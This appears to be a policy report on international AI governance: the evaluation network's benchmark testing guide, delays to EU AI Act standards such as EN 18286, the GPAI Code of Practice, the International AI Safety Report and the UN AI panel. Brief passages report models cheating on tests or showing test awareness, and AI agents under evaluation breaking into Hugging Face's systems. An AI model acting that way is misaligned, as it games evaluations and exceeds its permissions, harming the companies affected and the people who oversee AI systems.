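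1. *Objectives.* The evaluator writes down why the bank wants the test and defines the skill precisely, including what the test won't cover. If the skill has several parts, such as knowing the rules and doing the arithmetic, the evaluator measures them separately.
2. *Choice of benchmark.* The evaluator surveys existing benchmarks, reads some of their questions and rules out any that are too easy or too hard to tell the models apart. Another thing to check is the risk of contamination, which happens when a model has seen the questions during training.
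3. *Comparability.* Both models face the same scoring rules and the same grader. Whether they should also get the same prompt depends on the objective. If the bank wants to know the best that each model can do, each should get a prompt that suits it.
4. *Capability elicitation.* The evaluator divides the questions into three separate sets: two to five for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator doesn't look at the last set while tuning, and keeps a record of every setting, including the discarded ones.
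5. *Logs.* After a few small trial runs, the evaluator runs the full test and keeps complete records of what the model and the judge wrote, along with the model version, the company hosting it and all the settings.
6. *Debugging.* The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failures, to look for misunderstood instructions and formatting errors. The model may also have cheated, for example by finding the answers online, or shown signs of knowing that it was taking a test.

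People should also grade a representative sample of the answers to check the judge model. This would have caught many of the judging errors in the Network's own joint exercises.

The three sets of questions prevent a common mistake. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score on the same questions is partly reporting luck. On a small benchmark, though, the split makes the final score less precise. If the evaluator keeps a quarter of 200 questions for the final score, that leaves 50. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, twice what it would be with all 200. The members do call their percentages a rule of thumb and suggest calculating in advance how many questions a test needs.

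The members suggest comparing results on the trial set with the developer's published scores to check whether the company hosting a model is running it in a degraded form, but the trial set is too small for this. It contains only two to five questions. A model whose accuracy had fallen from 80% to 60% would get three out of five right on average instead of four, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The much larger tuning set would be better for this check.

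### What it leaves out

The members chose automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run them first. They exclude several other kinds of work from the guide:

- safeguard testing, in which testers try to get past a model's protections, including automated checks of whether it refuses harmful requests;
- tests of agents;
- human uplift studies, which measure whether people do a task better with a model than with, say, an internet search;
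- propensity tests, which measure how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do;
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model works at a professional level;
- building new tests;
- interpreting the results.

The bank could manage without most of these, but a government that wants to know whether a model would help someone make a weapon would need to know how much the model adds to what people can already do, whether its safeguards hold and what score should cause alarm.

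The guide also contains very little of the Network's own experience. It excludes safeguards and agents, the subjects of the joint exercises of February and July 2025, and none of the 27 works in its bibliography is a report on a joint exercise. It gives no advice on testing in several languages, although the members had listed this among their points of agreement only five months earlier.

### How much of the guide is American

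On 30 January 2026, two weeks before the members announced their points of agreement, CAISI published a draft called NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

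The Network's guide has the first two parts, under almost the same titles, but no counterpart to the third. Its main text mentions the American draft ten times, usually to refer readers to it for more detail, and borrows three of its principles for designing a test (comparability, resemblance to real use and control of costs). An evaluator who wants full instructions therefore needs both documents.

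Other members contributed too. The UK institute provided the advice on dividing up the questions, as well as Inspect, one of the two testing programs the members recommend. Singapore provided the other program, Moonshot, and a starter kit that is the source of several practical points about choosing measures and running trials.

A larger weakness is that the American text was not final. NIST took comments until 31 March, and the members still cited the initial draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, pointed NIST to research on how reliable agents are. If NIST revises its text in response to such comments, the guide will cite an outdated version.

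### Why the United States stayed

CAISI has been open about its reasons for taking part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it says it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the points agreed in San Diego reflect many of its own efforts, including the draft, and that it will keep advocating for US interests. US officials spoke more about safety in 2024, but self-interest was already a motive. They hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of rules that "could hamper innovation".

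One explanation for the guide is that the narrower mandate made agreement possible by keeping the United States in the Network. The timing fits. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists every member except the United States as a participant in the February 2025 exercise, and the United States was also missing in July. By December it was hosting the meeting. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary had told CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices, and a presentation by NIST (2026) lists the science of measuring and evaluating models among its tasks under the US government's AI Action Plan. Attending a Network devoted to measurement was therefore easy for CAISI's staff to justify in Washington.

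This evidence is still circumstantial, because nobody has published an American demand to drop "safety" from the name or an American threat to leave. The United States was also taking part again before the members confirmed the new name, so the change can't have been the only thing that brought the country back, unless the members had privately agreed on the name earlier.

A less flattering explanation is that the members reached agreement by dropping the hardest safety questions. They did drop them, or at least postpone them. Before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues had urged the Network to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say how they will handle dangerous models. The guide doesn't cover these frameworks, and its advice doesn't extend to deciding whether a model is too risky.

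But American resistance is a poor explanation for two of the omissions. The guide leaves out tests of agents and the analysis of results, while CAISI intended its own draft to cover agents as well as models and included a whole part on analysing results. It seems more likely that the members began with the topic on which they had the most settled advice. They also had little to give up. Under the broader mandate of 2024, they had agreed on six adjectives for risk assessments and, as far as the public record shows, never got further.

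The narrower mandate probably helped, both by suiting CAISI and by giving the members a subject on which they could agree in detail. But it left the Network's published programme with nothing on safeguards or on how models tend to behave. The members say they may cover these areas in future publications. If they produce guidance on agents but never on these areas, it will be much harder to dismiss the suspicion that they are avoiding the hard questions.

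### Who has used it?

There is little evidence so far that anyone has used the guide. The Canadian paper on disclosure cites it and describes its own proposals as consistent with it, but Canada is a member of the network and helped produce the guide. No regulator, AI company or independent evaluator appears to have said publicly that it used the guide. The guide is only five months old, but for now it stays on the third step of the output ladder.

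The next guide is supposed to cover the evaluation of agents, which the members left out of this one. They discussed its difficulties when they met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, and the UK AI Security Institute said that further guidance would focus particularly on what agents can do. It gave no date, and no second guide seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

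## Why did Europe's AI standards run late despite a legal order and a deadline?

Unlike the Network, JTC 21 has an order from the European Commission, a written deadline, and companies that need its work to comply with a law. But the first of its AI Act standards reached the Official Journal only on 14 October 2026, about thirteen and a half months after the deadline. Drafting took most of the time because of two problems that a deadline could not fix: engineers had little agreed practice on the subjects the standards covered, and the law was unfinished for the first year.

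### From an order to the Official Journal

EN 18286, the quality management standard, appears to be the only one that has completed the whole procedure so far. Its dates show how long each stage took.

1. *Request.* The Commission sent the first AI order on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC could have refused it, but they accepted.
2. *Drafting.* Experts in one of JTC 21's working groups write the text and work through each other's comments. For EN 18286 this stage lasted until October 2025, about 29 months after the order.
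3. *Public enquiry.* The national standards bodies invite comments and vote on the draft. Anyone in a member country can comment. This enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, after about three months.
4. *Formal vote.* Once the drafters have dealt with the comments, the national bodies vote on the final text. Consumer, environmental and trade-union groups can add an opinion, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, officials count votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for an inner group, whose result decides if the two differ. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows a vote on EN 18286 closing on 11 June 2026.
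5. *Publication.* CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, the date in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.
6. *Commission assessment.* Officials compare the standard with the law. Their checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests. An annex must show which clause covers which legal requirement.
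7. *Official Journal.* The Commission published the reference on 14 October and announced it on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards.

The whole process took nearly 41 months. Everything after the drafting stage fitted into less than a year.

### What the presumption is worth to a company

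The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The AI Act sets general requirements for these systems. For example, software for ranking job applicants must be appropriately accurate. Without a harmonised standard, the company selling it has to work out what "appropriate" means and persuade the authorities that its interpretation is right. Following a harmonised standard gives the company a presumption of conformity, which shifts that burden to the authorities.

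EN 18286 gives the company this advantage only for Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. The company has to assign responsibilities, keep records, control changes to the software, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The standard doesn't set out how accurate the rankings should be or how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable, which are questions for other standards. For more information on fundamental rights, the October 2025 draft referred readers to the risk management standard, which was still a working draft.

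EN 18286 considerably changes the paperwork for the company with the ranking software, but it leaves the hardest questions about the product open. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything," which overstates the effect on this company.

### A record of slipping dates

CEN and CENELEC told the Commission in September 2024 that the work faced "significant delays". In February 2025 the standards committee, JTC 21, sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter on the committee's work, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). About a dozen officials then reviewed all the drafts. In a later reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission recalled problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

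On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its order with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which matched the final version of the AI Act and required progress reports every three months. The new order set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away. No draft standard under the order had yet entered public enquiry, which alone takes about three months, so the deadline was already impossible to meet when the Commission signed the decision.

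In October 2025 the standards bodies announced a new target, the last quarter of 2026. A more detailed calendar followed in November, with strict time limits for settling comments.

The length of the delay depends on whether it is measured to a standard's adoption or to its publication by the Commission. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to draft the standards by 31 August 2025, and they adopted EN 18286 about ten and a half months after that deadline. The Commission's assessment and publication took another three months. For the other subjects, the delay had passed 15 months by early December 2026 and was still growing.

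The table compares the December 2025 forecasts in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) with the latest recorded status. Most of the later information comes from a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), and from the drafts themselves, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The Cypriot standards body, CYS, also listed the risk management and cybersecurity drafts as in public enquiry, with a date of 11 July 2026.

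| Subject | Draft | Forecast in December 2025 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Complete draft by mid-December | In enquiry, May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | New draft by Christmas | In enquiry, mid-2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | In enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
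| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Enquiry from 23 January 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Originally prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry from 11 February 2026 | Not on Luxembourg's July list under this title |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft by early 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Working draft by early 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |
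| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Enquiry by February 2026 | Under development, July 2026 |

Luxembourg's list also puts drafts in enquiry under "development", so some of these may be further along than they look. A single document covered logging, transparency and human oversight in December, and the drafters had split it into three by July. A narrower standard on measuring the accuracy of computer vision went to enquiry on 19 March 2026, according to a list from ISS, the Serbian standards institute. No results of the enquiries that began in 2026 seem to be public.

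By July 2026 the committee had published 18 documents, most of which the Commission's order didn't require. One of them sets out what a professional AI ethicist should know, and it came out before the standard on managing the risks of AI.

### Why the drafting took so long

The committee had a large workload, but it chose part of it itself. The Commission had ordered standards on ten subjects, while *Making digital regulation work*, a March 2025 article on the OECD's AI policy site, put the total at about 35 standards and mentioned that the Commission had criticised the number. The size of the workload also does little to explain why one standard on quality management took 29 months to draft.

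The lack of existing practice explains more of the delay. Standards committees usually write down methods that engineers already use and then argue about the details. In its revised order, the Commission called the subjects "technically complex and novel". On bias, for example, statisticians have several definitions of equal treatment, a system usually can't satisfy all of them at once, and engineers have no settled custom for choosing between them. The drafters had to make that choice and then describe a test that outsiders could reproduce.

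The order in which the drafts advanced fits this explanation. Quality management, the subject with the most practice to build on, came first. Companies have used the general standard ISO 9001 for decades, and makers of medical devices have their own standard. Datasets and bias still had no working draft at the end of 2025. Cybersecurity fits less well. It is an old field with plenty of standards, yet when the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in late 2025, it asked for so many improvements that the drafters rewrote it.

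International standards could have saved time, and JTC 21 adopted some of them. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 had published in December 2023. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the first official sign that it would be unsuitable came in May 2024. The Commission later ruled it unsuitable because its purpose and concept of risk differ from those of the AI Act. In ISO's management standards, risk means uncertainty about whether an organisation will reach its own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to other people, including harm to their fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well while its software rejected qualified applicants because of their age.

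The committee also started work before the law was finished. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than 14 months after the first order, and the order matching its final text came almost a year later. In October 2024 the Commission's Joint Research Centre was still explaining to the drafters what the standards should look like, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*.

A comparison with the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, suggests that this mattered. The EU published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard for it exactly two years later. The Cyber Resilience Act appeared in the Official Journal in November 2024, and its first standard also came out two years later, on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Two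 cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if two years from the final text is a normal pace, a deadline 13 months after the AI Act's publication was never realistic.

The consensus rules probably made all of this worse. The risk management group had to work through more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, lists trustworthiness, datasets and bias as the subjects where agreement was hardest. These subjects also have little established practice, and EN 18286 passed under the same rules, so it is hard to tell how much delay the rules caused by themselves.

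At JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, Commission officials instead attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Some evidence supports this. The datasets group was appealing for contributions, and the committee had issued a paper with tips on coping with stress from heavy workloads. But the explanation is also convenient for the Commission, because it leaves out the late order and the drafts that officials sent back.

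### The shortcut of October 2025

Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. The committee would then leave any enquiry comments for the next version, and start work on that version immediately after publication.

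Several committee members objected and, according to CMS, warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two bodies replied that the working groups would still see each draft "for information and final comments", that the enquiry would stay open to everyone, and that the measure was temporary.

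The reply is reasonable about the enquiry but less so about the small group. An expert who receives a nearly finished text for final comments has much less influence than one who helps to write it. Postponing comments also has a price for companies, which may have to build their procedures around a first version that its authors already plan to correct. (The openness of the process was still in dispute on 27 November 2026, the date of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).)

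The temporary measure will become permanent in a milder form. From early 2027, direct publication after a successful enquiry will be the normal route for all European standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. The committee must first have considered all the comments, and the vote will still be required if it makes technical changes.

The dates show little sign that the measures sped up the work. They did not speed up EN 18286, whose draft was ready for enquiry when the boards met and still seems to have gone through a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC didn't name the six drafts for the small group, but CMS describes them as covering trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The logging draft, part of the trustworthiness series, entered enquiry about four months later than the committee forecast once the measures were in place. The risk management draft, apparently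 outside the fast track, entered enquiry in the same month. There is no sign that the drafts on datasets and bias have reached enquiry.

These drafts might have taken even longer without the small group, but nobody can check that. Skipping the vote hasn't had a fair test, because it can only help once an enquiry has ended. On EN 18286, the formal vote closed about four and a half months after the enquiry did. Skipping the vote could have saved at most that long, and part of that time went on answering comments. The small group at least targeted the stage where the committee had lost 29 months. Most of the standards were almost certain to miss the late 2026 target, since only EN 18286 seems to have been referenced in the Official Journal by early December.

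### The law moves instead

The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed starting them only when standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

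Under this plan, companies with experts on JTC 21 could have delayed their own duties by prolonging an argument over a clause. Parliament and the member states dropped the link between the duties and the standards, and applied the plan's latest start dates to everyone. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than originally scheduled. In a compromise text from May, the Council of the EU (2026) gave the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason for the postponement. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first duties would have applied.

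Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would have helped companies less, because it carries no presumption of conformity. JTC 21 was also preparing a stopgap report to show companies what the coming standards would contain, but the report was still under development in July 2026.

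Missing the deadline therefore had few consequences for the standards bodies. The Commission's order contains no penalty, and the officials ruled out their strongest threat while the drafts were still late. They had reason to be patient, since they wanted standards that industry would accept, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that could have refused the work. But an expert on the committee who saw the deadline move in 2025 and the law itself change in 2026 would have little reason to treat the next date as final.

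Still, deadlines can work after a postponement. The EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, such as phones and smart watches, were due to apply from August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year because the standards weren't ready. It published the references to the standards, with restrictions, in January 2025, about six months before the new date, and the rules took effect on time. The AI deadlines also had some effect. The approach of August 2026 pushed the boards to take their exceptional measures, though it's unclear what those achieved, and EN 18286 was finished three weeks before the duties would have begun.

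The next date in the order is 28 February 2027, when the order expires. *Making digital regulation work* estimates that a company needs six to twelve months to put one standard into practice. To be ready by 2 December 2027, companies would therefore need the remaining standards between December 2026 and June 2027.

EN 18286 took almost nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to publication in the Official Journal. At that pace, the risk management standard would be published around May 2027, giving companies about seven months before the duties begin in December. A draft on bias or datasets that entered enquiry in January 2027 wouldn't be published until December. Skipping the formal vote could bring that forward to August at best, which would give companies only about four months.

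## Why do small expert groups finish sooner, and what do they give up?

The AI Act also required a Code of Practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The European Commission appointed a small group of independent experts to write it outside JTC 21. They finished about ten weeks after their legal deadline, while JTC 21's first standard was more than ten months late. Hand-picked experts also write the International AI Safety Report and sit on a new UN scientific panel, and both groups have published in time for the meetings at which governments planned to discuss their work. All three groups are fast mainly because nobody can hold up the text by objecting to it. In exchange, their documents bind no state and leave many of the hardest choices to others.

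### A code in eleven months

The Code helps companies such as OpenAI and Google show that they meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, and the work went as follows:

1. *Call.* On 30 July 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited organisations and experts to take part. Hundreds of people from industry, universities and civil society did so, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
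2. *Chairs.* The AI Office picked chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups from the independent experts who had applied. World Internet Conference (2025) puts the number of drafters at 13.
3. *Drafting rounds.* The chairs wrote each draft. Participants could comment in online meetings or, as the European Commission explained at the time, in writing within two weeks. The last of three rounds began when the European Commission published the third draft on 11 March 2025.
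4. *Publication.* The final version came out on 10 July 2025, 69 days after the deadline. That was still three weeks before the companies' legal duties began, as Andrews noted in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
5. *Approval.* The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the Code was adequate.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork. The Code offers a smaller legal benefit than a harmonised standard, because following it carries no presumption of conformity.

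About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Meta refused. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and the Commission didn't explain the lower number. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, were not on the list.

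These numbers overstate the reach of the safety chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. But several of those companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2 August 2026). The AI Office chairs the signatories' taskforce, which is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. On 28 October the Commission published a study of how to interpret one of the Code's commitments, and the Network's July guide also cites the Code. The Code has a good claim to the top step of the output ladder because developers outside the drafting group have committed to following it. But a signature is only a promise, and a company changing a test or delaying a model because of the Code would be better evidence.

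### A report that governments can't edit

According to *International AI Safety Report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Yoshua Bengio has led the International AI Safety Report since the Bletchley summit, and 96 experts contributed to its first edition, which appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. A "Key Update" followed in October, and the second edition in February 2026, in time for India's AI Impact Summit.

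Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text and works with two lead writers and a team of more than 30. Outside specialists comment on early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then goes to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of members nominated by national governments. The writers consider all the comments and use them "where appropriate". Reviewers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can therefore criticise what the report says about their industry, but they can't delete it. Governments can't delete it either, because the advisory panel gives "technical feedback only".

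The secretariat has 14 named staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated someone to the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States is not on the list, which seems complete because the number of countries matches the total that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They don't explain the absence. It isn't quite a refusal to endorse the report, because they say the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Ministers from Britain and India did back it publicly by writing forewords, and researchers at American universities such as Stanford and MIT helped to write it.

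The 2026 edition covers less than the first, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. The writers consulted widely before making this decision themselves.

Governments can use the report as it stands, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has republished it. The clearest user is the UN's scientific panel, which cites it for the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers risk adopting rules that don't work if they act early and acting too late if they wait for solid evidence. But Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members, so the panel's citation is weak evidence that outsiders find the report useful.

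### Forty experts at the UN

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. It must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, which it presents to governments at a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It can also issue shorter briefs on specific topics, but it may not prescribe policy or deal with military uses of AI.

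The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in an open call for Panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to Newsday. Two Americans still serve on the Panel, because members sit in a personal capacity and don't need their government's support.

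On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They have since published:

- a Preliminary Report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva;
- a brief on 21 September about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
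- a brief on how countries can build up their own AI expertise, which the UN Innovation Network presented in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* on 20 November.

The UN had announced an "inaugural annual report" from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for July. The panel's members met the deadline by delivering something smaller, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel (2026) describes three months of work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

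The haste shows in small slips that repeated review would probably have caught. Several works, including the International AI Safety Report, appear twice in the list of 386 references. The members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous". The September brief came out as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders could have it when they met in New York.

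### Nobody can block the text

The table compares the three groups' documents with EN 18286, JTC 21's standard on quality management.

| Document | Start | Finish | Time | Treatment of objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Preliminary Report | First meeting, 3 March 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 4 months | "Broad consensus" is enough |
| Code of Practice | Call for participants, 30 July 2024 | 10 July 2025 | 11 months | The chairs decide |
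| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Planning, February 2025 | February 2026 | About 12 months | The writers decide |
| EN 18286 | Commission's order, 22 May 2023 | Adoption, 12 July 2026 | Nearly 38 months | The committee has to resolve substantial ones |

Each of the faster groups either has someone who can settle disagreements or can publish without settling them. Bengio makes the final decisions on the Safety Report, and the chairs wrote the Code. The UN panel's co-chairs have less power, since 40 members share responsibility for the text, but no member has to agree with every point. All three groups can publish a paragraph over an expert's objection, while in JTC 21 the same objection could occupy a working group for months.

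Governments don't negotiate the wording either, unlike in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where they approve the summary for policymakers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the climate panel's assessments take six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The UN doesn't review or approve the AI panel's findings. The Code is a partial exception because the Commission and the member states had to judge it, but they judged a finished text as a whole, which gives a single government much less room to bargain over a clause.

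A fixed deadline helps when someone has the power to cut material. Bengio's team and the UN panel had good reason to leave things out, because a summit would go ahead even if their report was late. The Code missed its legal deadline but was ready by 2 August 2025, when companies' duties began. JTC 21 also had a legal start date to work towards, but its members couldn't easily drop a disputed subject to meet it, and lawmakers eventually moved the date.

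Paid staff are a less convincing explanation, because the slower European standards bodies also have permanent staff, partly at the Commission's expense. The UN panel did have help with drafting and editing from three people at the United Nations University, who took instructions on content from the panel rather than from UN officials. Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund supported the work. The Safety Report has its secretariat in two institutes. But it is unclear how many of the experts who wrote the three faster documents were paid for it.

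### The same law at two speeds

The Code and the European standards are the best comparison because both support the AI Act and had deadlines in 2025. The Code was 69 days late, EN 18286 was about ten and a half months late, and the standards on the other nine subjects are still unfinished.

Part of this gap comes from when the drafting began, not from who did it. Work on the Code started after the EU had finished the law, whereas JTC 21 had to begin more than a year earlier. Counting from the Act's publication on 12 July 2024, the Code took almost exactly 12 months and EN 18286 took 24. The draft of EN 18286 was ready for public enquiry after about 15 months, so most of the remaining difference comes from the enquiry, the comments and the vote, none of which the Code required. The Code had its own consultation, but participants had two weeks to comment on a draft in writing, compared with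 about three months in the enquiry.

This comparison makes the committee look a little faster than it was, because its experts had already been working on the subject before the law was final. But the Code's drafters had an easier job in some respects. AI companies had started to write their own safety frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. The safety chapter's drafters could therefore draw on existing practice, while JTC 21's experts on bias had very little. The Code is also for a small group of model developers, while the standards have to work for anyone who sells high-risk AI, from hiring software to systems for critical infrastructure.

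The Code also left more to be worked out later. Its Commitment 8 requires a company to decide who is responsible for managing the most serious risks from its models, and divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. More than a year after the Code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) still had to address the question "How should Commitment 8 be interpreted?" It does so with a legal analysis of the commitment's wording and purpose, comparisons with other safety-critical industries, and a detailed checklist. A standard with a clause this open might have failed the Commission's assessment and gone back to the drafters.

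That may still be worthwhile. Companies had a usable text before their duties began, and the Commission can clarify it as problems appear. But lawyers now spend some of the time that the drafters saved, and a company that guessed wrong in 2025 may have to reorganise.

### Who picked the experts?

When a few people decide what a text says, how they are chosen matters more. Governments or international officials chose the leaders of the Code and the Safety Report, and the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members as a single list. Bengio leads one of these groups and co-chairs another, so his views on AI risk have an unusually large influence on what governments read. He is among the most cited researchers in the field, and his co-authors can disagree with him, but a government would get a more independent second opinion from someone else.

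The UN panel has drawn the most criticism. When the General Assembly appointed its members, Ukraine abstained and said that Russia's nominee was close to Russian state institutions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members must disclose their interests, but this doesn't remove any conflicts.

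Other critics object to how the panel frames its subject. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems, and that policies based on it will overlook them too. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the brief on the Hugging Face break-in. It argues that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel should have focused on the company's security, oversight and legal liability instead of the model's goals.

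The panel did address the company's part. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked", but the panel called it a graver concern that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Informed people can disagree about which matters more. Tucker and colleagues published an opinion piece two weeks after the brief. If the brief had been a European standard, they could have submitted their objections during a public enquiry, and the drafters would have had to deal with them.

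Clear rules on how the panel settles disagreements would help. In February, Britain's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the result. The resolution that created the panel left these matters open because governments couldn't agree on them. In October, Tucker and colleagues still counted the panel's "structural opacity" among its main faults.

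### Evidence is easier to agree on than rules

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel tells governments what to do. This makes agreement much easier, because scientists who disagree can report the disagreement. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress until 2030 could slow down, continue as before or accelerate dramatically, a statement that experts with very different forecasts can endorse.

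A rule has to be more definite than a scientific report. If a law requires extra safeguards once a model passes some level of ability, somebody has to choose the level, and a company whose model is just above it will want to know the reason. The experts who drafted the Code had to write commitments of this kind, which makes it the strongest evidence that appointed experts can do more than summarise research. But the Code took effect through an existing EU law, which companies that refused to sign must still obey, whereas neither scientific report obliges anyone to act.

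The lack of obligation matters most for the United States. It voted against the UN panel and has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but both groups published anyway, which they could not have done if they had needed American consent. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. The US government has the most influence over those companies, but it has no duty to respond to either report and had no part in approving findings it might later want to reject.

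## Which efforts among allied governments faded, and what did they lack?

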